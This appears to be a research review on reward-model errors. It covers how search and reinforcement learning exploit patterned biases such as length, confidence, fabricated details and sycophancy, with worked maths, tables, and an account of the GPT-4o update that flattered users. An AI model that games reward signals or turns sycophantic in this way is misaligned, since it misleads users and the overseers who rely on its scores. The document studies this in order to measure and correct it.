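In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting produced. The functions mapped seven bits to one bit, so there were 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. As with the program-length probabilities that Everitt and colleagues studied, this breaks invariance, because most reshufflings of a simple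 function's outputs are complex.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. With simple target functions, the networks made few mistakes on the new inputs. They did much worse on the simple targets when the researchers weakened the preference for simplicity by starting from parameters with a wider spread.

These results describe the learned function U, while the question is about the error e = U − V. Describing U and V is enough to describe e, so if both are simple, the errors can't be arbitrarily scattered. But if part of human judgment follows no rule, the errors will include that part. The results also come from small networks that read seven bits, which are very different from language models.

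Evidence from language models comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They prove that, with high probability, the error on a response is at most

b√(f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x)) + a constant,

where f(x) holds the last-layer features, M sums up the features of all the training responses, and b depends on the data and the chosen level of confidence. The bound is low for responses that resemble the training data and high for those that don't. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. It also gives only a ceiling, and the actual error can be small where the ceiling is high.

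To test the formula, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as V and trained a 7-billion-parameter one on its labels. During reinforcement learning on dialogue and on summarization, the estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between the two reward models' scores widened. Part of this agreement may arise because both quantities grow during training, so comparing responses from the same stage of training would be a better test.

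They also tried subtracting each response's uncertainty from its score during reinforcement learning. If errors were invariant, the features would give no reason to trust some scores less than others, so the subtraction shouldn't help. Judges preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary training by 33.5% to 27% on dialogue and by 50% to 30% on summaries, with the rest ties. The rounding suggests about 200 comparisons for dialogue and 100 for summaries, in which case the dialogue margin could easily be chance, but the summary margin probably isn't.

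### Features that accompany good answers

Random slips give errors a pattern but don't push them in a consistent direction across reward models, whereas training data can. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, on which all four of the reward models they tested had been trained. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

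People also preferred lists in the rewritten pairs, so the figure for lists is not by itself evidence of error. The result for jargon is more revealing, because people favored jargon less in pairs rewritten to differ mainly in jargon than in the training data. A plausible explanation is that annotators chose answers for their knowledge, and knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms. However, the two sets of prompts differ, and the rewriting may have made the jargon unusually conspicuous.

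A reward model can learn to favor jargon in this way even if no annotator makes a mistake. Suppose that answers with jargon are on average 1 point better in content, although jargon itself is worth nothing. Within each group, content varies with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model reads content imperfectly, with independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. If s is its reading and j is 1 for an answer with jargon and 0 otherwise, the best possible estimate of quality is

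0.5s + 0.5j.

Of two answers with the same content, the one with jargon therefore scores half a point higher on average. The reward model uses jargon as a clue to content, which it can't measure reliably. Its errors average zero both among answers with jargon and among answers without it, so comparing the two averages would not reveal the bias. Comparing answers of equal quality would reveal it, so the test for invariance has to hold V fixed.

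### Several reward functions fit the same comparisons

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that preference labels record which answer won but not why. A reward model can therefore learn a feature that merely accompanies quality, and sometimes the data contain nothing to distinguish the two.

Suppose that every accurate answer in the training data is confident and every inaccurate one is hesitant. True quality is 1 for accurate answers and 0 for the rest. A reward model can fit the comparisons by giving all its weight to accuracy or all of it to confidence. Gradient descent starting from zero weights treats the two features identically and gives each a weight of 0.5. The resulting scores are correct for both kinds of answer in the training data. But a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one both score 0.5, so the reward model overrates the first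 by 0.5 and underrates the second by 0.5. Reward models trained this way on any sample of such data would repeat the error, which resembles the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured.

Collecting more of the same comparisons would not help. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data don't fully determine the reward, however large the sample, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. New data help if they include answers that are confident but wrong, or accurate but hesitant.

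Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley-Terry training minimizes the mismatch between predicted and actual preferences, averaged only over the pairs that annotators compared. If annotators compare Brief with Recipe and Full with Padded, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, adding 10 to the scores of both Full and Padded changes none of the predictions for the compared pairs. The reward model will still put all four responses on one scale, and its features and starting point will determine how the two pairs score relative to each other.

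Their "connectivity" measure describes how firmly the comparisons in a training set determine the scores on the test responses. They tried it on real data by training linear reward models on the features of a Llama model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers, with labels from a stronger reward model. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy, and training on SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity, gave 78.4%. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety, had lower connectivity and gave 74.0% and 74.8%.

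Connectivity does not explain the whole ranking, since UltraFeedback had less of it than SHP but larger gaps between the scores of good and bad answers. The ranking also covers only four datasets. Still, the features, the amount of data and the test were the same for each dataset, so the differences in accuracy came from the comparisons the reward models were trained on.

### What the pretrained model contributes

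Where the comparisons don't determine a score, the score depends partly on the model's initial parameters. In a linear model, gradient descent moves the weights only along the feature differences that occur in the training pairs. The weights keep their initial values in any other direction unless the developer adds a penalty that shrinks them. A reward model gets most of its initial parameters, and with them its initial features, from a pretrained language model.

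*RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, many of which add small trainable parts to a pretrained model. Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effects on accuracy and calibration.

Christian and colleagues traced a specific bias to the language models underlying reward models. Llama-based reward models favor words about achievement, while Gemma-based ones favor words about relationships. The underlying language models' probabilities for these words tilt the same way, both before and after instruction training. The logarithm of the ratio between two language models' probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. Using the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, and weighting each word by how likely the models are to say it, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma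 model. The gap generally grew with model size.

They then tracked the bias during reward-model training. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 training steps, and then stayed nearly constant for the remaining two thirds of training. In runs with different amounts of data, overcoming most of the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more.

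That threshold does not hold for all reward models. Those built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from other developers still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, but their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the bias. All these tests used single words and covered one contrast of values, so other inherited biases may fade faster or slower.

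### A reward model that only memorizes

The argument so far depends on the reward model generalizing from one response to another. Suppose instead that it only memorizes, storing one annotator's rating as the score for each response, and that each rating is the true quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. The model's errors on those responses are then the noise terms, so their joint distribution is exactly permutation-invariant.

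The model has nothing stored for a response it has never seen, so it must return some default, such as the average rating m. The error is m − V, which is positive for poor responses and negative for good ones, so anyone who knows what people value can predict it.

Learning from comparisons can break invariance even on the memorized responses. Zhu and colleagues treat separate scores as a special case of their linear model, with one feature for each response. The errors then depend on which pairs of responses annotators compare. Suppose each comparison measures the gap in quality between two responses with independent noise of variance 1, and annotators compare Brief with Recipe, Recipe with Full, and Full with Padded. The measured gap between Brief and Recipe has a variance of 1, but the gap between Brief and Padded has a variance of 3 because it is the sum of three measured gaps. If annotators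 compare all six pairs once, every gap has the same variance, 1/2.

Mingard and colleagues describe a learner whose mistakes on new inputs have no pattern, but it is a poor learner. It picks at random, with equal probability, from all the functions that fit the training data. After it has seen 64 of the 128 inputs, 2^64 functions still fit, and half of them give the wrong answer on any given new input. The learner is therefore wrong half the time on new inputs, regardless of their features.

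Reward models judge new responses far better than memorization would allow. The one that Pukdee and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF agreed with 74.0% of the labels on a different dataset, where memorized scores would have agreed with about 50%. A reward model trained on 77,000 comparisons has been trained on at most 154,000 responses, so even if it memorized the noise on all of them, nearly every response a search could try would be new to it.

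## How much faster directed search finds exploits

A pattern in a reward model's errors makes exploits easy to find only if it identifies large errors and the search can follow it. To follow it, the search must produce responses with the right feature and get some signal that they are worth producing. Known biases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### The saving from one feature

Suppose a prompt has 1,000,000 possible responses, of which 100 are exploits. Blind search needs about 9,900 evaluations on average to find the first. If all 100 exploits lie among 1,000 responses that share a feature, a searcher who knows the feature can search only those responses and needs about 10 evaluations on average.

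Finding the feature also takes evaluations. Suppose there are 100 candidate features, each belonging to a different group of 1,000 responses, and only one of them marks the exploits. A searcher who repeatedly cycles through the groups, trying one new response from each, needs about 940 evaluations on average. With 1,000 candidates, the groups cover all million responses and the average is about 9,400, hardly better than blind search. A short list of candidates therefore speeds up the search a lot, but merely believing that some rare feature marks the exploits barely helps. The list is even more useful if the same feature works on other prompts. With 100 candidates, finding one exploit on each of 50 prompts takes about 1,400 evaluations in total, against about 495,000 for blind search.

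The speedup depends mostly on how rare the feature is. If only half of the exploits were in the group of 1,000, the search would still take only about 20 evaluations. But if all the exploits were long answers, and half of all answers were long, searching just the long answers would only cut the number of evaluations from 9,900 to about 4,950.

Most real features shift the errors of responses that have them, but some large errors also occur in responses without them. The table shows how many times more common large errors are among responses with the feature. It assumes that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that responses with the feature have a higher average error but the same spread.

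| Rise in average error | Errors above 3 | Errors above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4.6 times | 7.3 times |
| 1 | 17 times | 43 times |
| 2 | 118 times | 718 times |
| 3 | 370 times | 5,000 times |

If a feature has a correlation of 0.1 with error, responses that are 2 standard deviations above average on the feature have an average error about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A statistical test on thousands of responses would easily detect that correlation, but using it would only halve the search. Shortening the search a thousandfold requires a feature that moves the error by several standard deviations.

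### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

A search can move the error that far if the error keeps growing along some feature, because each success gives a better starting point for the next try. Suppose the error is proportional to a feature that varies among a language model's responses with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 320 responses is about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. A searcher could instead draw 64 responses, the best of which is at about 2.3, adjust the model so that its responses center on that one, and draw 64 more. Five rounds also take 320 draws but end about 11.7 standard deviations above the original average, which blind sampling would need about 10^31 draws to reach.

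If the errors were permutation-invariant, the adjustments would achieve nothing, and the five rounds would do no better on average than 320 ordinary draws.

Reinforcement learning resembles this stepwise search, with much smaller steps. It gains less than best-of-n per nat of KL divergence, but that doesn't mean it is slower, because KL divergence measures how far the distribution of responses has moved, and the number of samples needed to move it depends on the method. Shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations produces a divergence of δ²/2 nats, so a shift of 10 standard deviations produces 50 nats. Best-of-n reaches 50 nats when log n − (n − 1)/n = 50, which requires an n of about 10^22. The best of that many samples would be about 9.8 standard deviations above the average. The stepwise search gets almost equally far for the same divergence with only about 300 draws.

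In practice, training also changes the language model in ways unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues point out that these changes raise the divergence without raising either the score or the true quality. If the model in this example also drifted by 10 standard deviations on each of three unrelated features, the divergence would be 200 nats. Reinforcement learning therefore looks inefficient per nat, even when it needs far fewer samples.

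The gap in compute between reinforcement learning and best-of-n widens quickly as divergence grows. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Going from 10 nats to 50 would then take about 2.2 times as many steps, while best-of-n would need about 2 × 10^17 times as many samples. Training also carries over to the next prompt, which needs only one sample, whereas best-of-n must draw all n samples again.

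Sampling is competitive with reinforcement learning for small amounts of optimization. OpenAI reports that best-of-64 sampling outperformed reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, although best-of-64 may have benefited from visiting many more websites.

Blind search can also find exploits quickly when the reward model is weak. Gao and colleagues report best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", selected using a reward model with only 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 chose "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which scored much higher than the sponge but had lower true quality. Best-of-30,000 chose a pothole, which the gold reward model rated slightly above the sponge. Few people would agree with that rating, so V in these experiments is also an imperfect measure of quality.

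### The fitted curves and their successors

Gao and colleagues optimized against reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They described true quality R, measured from the original language model's average, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the result for n = 60,000.

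Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the original quality at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the original quality at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. β shrank smoothly as reward models grew.

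The difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n mostly disappeared when Gao and colleagues compared true quality with the reward-model score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between score and quality at first, but its quality peaked higher than best-of-n's. So it does not clearly find worse errors than best-of-n at the same score. Its advantage is reaching scores that best-of-n could match only with an impossible number of samples.

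The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's comparisons and found that the formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. Optimizers that have little capacity or are tightly constrained may therefore follow the simplest patterns available.

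Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal variables is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. The comparisons provide no information about any other response. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit by only about 40%, taking p as 1.

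To test the formula, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest quality best-of-n achieved rose almost linearly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in M. However, a linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the √(log M) result. √(log M) fit significantly better than log M only for the two larger models.

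The experiment by Aouad and colleagues leaves open how much faster a directed search would find exploits. Both of their optimization methods used a fixed pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. One picked the highest-scoring of n responses, and the other gave more weight to responses with higher scores, as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Neither could generate a new kind of response based on earlier scores. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model resembles picking from independent normal variables, but this does not mean that there are no patterns to exploit. They tested on prompts that were absent from the training data, so the reward models could succeed only by generalizing from one response to another, which is impossible in a world without patterns.

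### What falling quality implies about the errors

The fall in true quality is itself evidence about the errors. Suppose that the error is independent of quality and has the probability density f. Given a score u, the odds that a response has the higher quality v′ and not the lower quality v are the odds before seeing the score, multiplied by

f(u − v′)/f(u − v).

If the logarithm of f is concave, as it is for the normal distribution, this ratio never falls as u rises, so a higher score never lowers the expected quality, whatever the distribution of quality. Since best-of-n picks higher scores as n grows, the average quality of its choice can't decline. If it does decline, either the errors depend on quality or the logarithm of f isn't concave.

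The error distribution could be heavy-tailed, with a few enormous errors that have nothing to do with quality. Even with formally light tails, the quality of the selected response can fall temporarily as the sample grows. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, except that one response in 1,000, regardless of quality, gets an extra error of 10. Best-of-100 selects a response that is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean, because the sample usually contains none of these outliers. With best-of-1,000, this drops to about 1.0, because the sample often contains one or two outliers, which outscore the other responses regardless of quality. With best-of-100,000, it rises again to about 1.8, because the sample contains about a hundred outliers and the better ones tend to score highest.

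Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three tests, but an outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous. The tests measured the total score U, and Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too, since a light-tailed sum rarely has heavy-tailed parts. A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000.

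From this they conclude that the declines Gao and colleagues saw probably come from dependence between error and quality. They suggest that optimizing for high error may bring out features people dislike. They concede that a stronger search might have found heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while open ones do not. Their light-tail theorem also concerns the limit of weak penalties, so it does not rule out a temporary fall like the one in the example.

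Reinforcement learning gives stronger evidence that the errors depend on the input. If they were permutation invariant, even with heavy tails, the score on new responses could rise only if quality rose, but Gao and colleagues saw the score keep rising while quality fell. Heavy tails could explain this only if the language model had learned to repeat particular responses with inflated scores. A simpler explanation is that some feature raises the score on many different responses. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

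### Searching with gradients

The no-free-lunch theorem does not cover gradient methods, which can find text that no amount of sampling would produce. But with the reward model's parameters, one can compute only the gradient of the score, and following it leads toward good answers as well as errors.

Kwa and colleagues used gradients to search for 133-token strings that Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The search took about eight hours on one processor. The highest-scoring string had a log-probability of −1,339.70 under the Llama model they used for comparison, so sampling from that model would take about 10^582 draws to produce it once. On average, each token in the string had about a 1 in 24,000 chance of coming next.

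The string scored a modest 2.24, though, compared with an average of about −0.33 for the language model's ordinary responses. A language model that produced this string 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13.35 nats, but its average score would be only 0.026 higher. Sampling only from the top one in about 630,000 of the original model's responses would give the same divergence, and Kwa and colleagues say it would raise the score far more.

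This search moved very far from ordinary text but didn't find an extremely high score. Kwa and colleagues did not measure the string's true quality, so they can't say how much of its score was error. They also searched a negligible fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings and expect that better methods could find more. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that, on newer reward models, optimized text scored above good answers, while random token strings scored far below them.

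### Language models that propose biases

Prior knowledge shortens the search for exploits by supplying candidates to test. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like and how graders go wrong, so researchers now use them to guess a reward model's biases from a few scored examples.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to name the features that made a reward model prefer one response to another. They tested each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six possible ways to exploit a reward model based on Mistral 7B. These included padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, and adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty. For example, where an answer predicts that a model's accuracy will be around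 70%, the rewrite adds that one can be "roughly 80–90%" confident of this.

The figure of 50 pairs excludes the many other pairs on which He and colleagues had already trained their explainer, using feedback from the same reward model. That training data included collections made to show known reward-model biases. Individual explanations are also unreliable. On new pairs, for fewer than half of the explanations did the score change in the expected direction both when the rewriter added the feature and when it removed it. No humans rated the rewritten answers, so the six features are only possible errors.

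*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) required evidence that the reward model was wrong, although the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, not a person. A language model read sampled responses with their scores and proposed features that might be raising the scores. Other language models edited responses to add or remove each feature. Each round kept the features that came closest to combining strong approval from the reward model with strong disapproval from the judge, then generated variations on them. The final list included only features that the reward model favored and the judge disfavored.

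Wang and colleagues applied this search to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on a standard benchmark. The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases across seven of them. Ten of the 17 passed a statistical test on new questions. On questions about invented events, for example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a made-up quotation from a named official. In a test of a broader version of this bias, adding false but plausible details raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 15.6% of the time.

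Their strangest finding was that on questions about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. One sampled answer contained a typing mistake, so the language model first proposed spelling errors, then repeated words, and both lowered the score. It then proposed extra spacing, which raised the score. A search that kept only changes that raised the score would have stopped pursuing these variations before reaching the bias.

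Language models almost never put three spaces between words, so reinforcement learning would probably never discover the reward model's preference for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model optimized against a reward model may not learn every bias they find. An auditor who can edit text freely can test patterns that a language model would rarely produce.

They also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of proposals into rounds. Refining the proposals over five rounds did best, three rounds came next, and proposing everything at once did worst. This compares directed and blind search over features instead of responses. They ran each version only once and only six topics produced usable results, so the ranking is tentative.

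Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the same kind of search on language models that judge pairs of answers, which are not reward models of the kind discussed here. Starting from seven known biases, the search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, with the most in the smallest judge. They counted a bias as valid if adding it to the wrong answers raised the judge's error rate at all, so a feature with no effect could often pass by luck.

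The biases also had small effects, raising the average error rate across the seven judges from 42.5% to 49.4%. A searcher looking for any misjudged pair would therefore find one only about 1.2 times as fast by using them. Even dozens of real patterns can speed up a search very little if each one only slightly changes judgments that were already close to guesses.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI tried to describe whole reward models in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to write grading instructions that make a language model agree with a given reward model. For one reward model, trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT users, the best instructions predicted about 76% of its choices on new pairs. Much of that agreement must come from preferences that people share, such as a liking for relevant answers. But the instructions also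 described a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone, and a tolerance for small inaccuracies in answers that deliver something concrete. These descriptions give a searcher a short list of possible exploits in plain English.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

An optimizer can also follow such a pattern when nobody is looking for it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

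OpenAI traced the problem partly to a change in the rewards. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI also said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the model's sycophancy and that OpenAI had not explicitly asked its testers to look for it. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but users in trials responded well, and OpenAI released it. Researchers had known about sycophancy for years, so anyone searching for exploits already had it as a candidate to test. The model still learned it in training, while the people checking the model were looking at tone and style.

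Whether this counts as reward-model error again depends on whose judgment V is. The users in the trials liked the new model, so the rewards may have been fairly accurate if V is what people approve of in the moment, but they were badly wrong if V is what people would want on reflection. The episode also doesn't show how much faster directed search is, because OpenAI has not published how many scored responses the training used or how often the earlier model flattered people to the same degree.

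## Whether the errors left after removing known biases are patternless

Most of the measurements that count against permutation invariance concern named features such as length, hedging and agreement with the user. A defender of the hypothesis can concede those features and claim only what is left. On this view the error is

e(x) = g₁f₁(x) + … + gₖfₖ(x) + r(x),

where f₁ to fₖ are the listed features of response x, each g measures how much the reward model overrates that feature, and only the remainder r is permutation-invariant, with V held fixed.

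### Invariance among responses with the same features

If two responses have the same listed features, swapping their errors only swaps their remainders, which leaves the probability unchanged. The errors are therefore invariant under any permutation within groups of responses that share all the listed features. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability. It is slightly weaker than an invariant remainder, because the errors can be more spread out in one group than in another.

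In the bread example, suppose the error of 3 has an 80% chance of being on one of the two long answers, Full and Padded, and is equally likely to be on either. Someone who tries the long answers first finds it in 1.9 tries on average, and someone who tries the short ones first needs 3.1. The order in which they try Full and Padded doesn't change these averages.

In general, swapping the errors on two untried responses in the same group gives an equally probable error function, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies within each group. The searcher only has to decide which group to try next, and past results can guide that choice, because several large errors in one group suggest that it contains more. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

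This would be good for developers, because if even the worst group had only one exploit per 100,000 responses, finding one would take about 100,000 tries with any search method.

The claim is nontrivial only if the list of features is short and fixed in advance. About 1,560 yes-or-no features could put each of the 10^470 possible 100-token responses in its own group, and the condition would then hold trivially because no group would contain two responses to swap. With a fixed list, a researcher can test the claim by shuffling errors within groups and checking whether some new feature predicts the real errors better than the shuffled ones.

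Taken literally, the weaker hypothesis also fails, because the covariance argument applies within groups too. In a linear reward model with 4,096 features, fixing seven of them leaves 4,089, so errors that differ between responses can be exactly invariant under permutation on at most 4,090 responses in a group. Attempts to remove biases give some evidence on whether a searcher can use the remaining pattern, which is what matters in practice.

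### Subtracting a bias

Lamparth and colleagues write the standard correction as

U′(x) = U(x) − g·f(x),

where f is the unwanted feature and g is its coefficient in a linear regression of the score on all the listed features over some test set. On that set, the corrected score has a coefficient of zero on f and unchanged coefficients on the other features.

The regression uses the score rather than the error. If true judgment gives the feature a weight v, the reward model overrates it by g − v, and subtracting all of g leaves an error of −v per unit. For example, if people dislike padding, a reward model corrected to ignore length will overrate padded answers.

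Fein and colleagues apply the same correction inside the reward model. They take the difference between its average last-layer activations on answers with and without the feature as a direction p, and remove that direction from every activation h. The score is w·h plus a constant, so this changes it from U to U − (w·p)(p·h). This is the formula above, with p·h as the model's internal measure of the feature and w·p as its coefficient.

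The method worked for length, hedging and, in three of five reward models, the position of an answer in a list. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. After the correction for hedging, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions they got right, and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong.

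The direction for confidence carried useful information as well as error. Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether it had got the question right. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Subtracting one and a half times as much reduced the correlation to about zero in both.

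Sycophancy was resistant to correction, since every setting that reduced agreement with users' mistakes made something else worse, such as by reducing agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular language models' writing styles as resistant, because it probably has several sources that vary with the prompt. These biases show that a reward model can keep patterned errors after a developer has tried to remove them. They don't refute the weaker hypothesis, because a defender can add "agrees with a mistaken user" to the list of features even if nobody can subtract it cleanly.

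### Correcting several biases at once

Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer also subtracts a direction, but it uses a separate strength for each bias and selects the biases to correct based on the responses in each new dataset. It covers length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. On three tests designed to expose bias, combining up to four corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 percentage points to 60.8%, by 18.0 points to 50.8%, and by 6.9 points to 73.9%.

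Many errors therefore remain, but these tests don't show whether they have a pattern. For instance, the second test is built from votes against the longer answer, and even a perfect reward model could score badly on it.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests this more clearly, using RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the better answer has the more elaborate style, pairs with matching styles, and pairs where the better answer is plainer. If the remaining errors are unrelated to style, accuracy should be similar on all three. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after a correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve to score as a function of length and subtracts it.

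| Reward model | Better answer more elaborate | Same style | Better answer plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, original | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, corrected | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX, original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

The GRM result is the best support I could construct for the weaker hypothesis from these figures.

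Subtracting length alone made the reward model's accuracy almost equal across the three kinds of pair. The model still chose wrongly about 31% of the time, so the correction changed where the errors fell much more than how many there were. In FsfairX, the same procedure reversed the bias.

Shinoda and colleagues also tried suppressing five style biases together by setting the neurons most correlated with each bias to their median activations. Accuracy fell on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, and they suggest this may be because the corrections interact. But the reported percentages fit a set of 279 pairs, which would mean that one reward model judged only three fewer pairs correctly and the other only two fewer.

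### A length penalty that raised confidence

Removing one bias can also make another worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning against a leading reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative. The chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the tests detected no change in sycophancy. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their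 original levels, so the penalty caused both to change.

One likely reason is that the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, so dropping a hedge raises the score as well as shortening the answer. The length penalty may also have been enough by itself, because at its highest setting it deducts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge. A run with the penalty but no reward model would help separate the two explanations. In either case, the corrected score overrates confident wrong answers.

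Other features also correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A preference for short answers could therefore favor sycophantic ones, although this didn't happen in the training experiment.

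### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it, even if the true quality of every response is known. Their proof uses responses with three features: length, confidence and quality. The true judgment of a response is its quality, but the reward model adds up all three features. The features are independent on the test set, so the correction subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality.

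The test set and reward model stay the same, but the correction is applied to four language models, each with a different correlation between length and the other two features. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raises a feature partly through its own weight in the score and partly through the weights of features correlated with it. Once length has no weight, the features correlated with it no longer get this indirect increase from length. With a KL penalty weight of 1, the correction changes the trained model's averages as follows.

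| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Substitution is defined broadly as any shift in another irrelevant feature when quality does not improve, so the third row qualifies even though confidence falls. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5, as it did in the training experiment.

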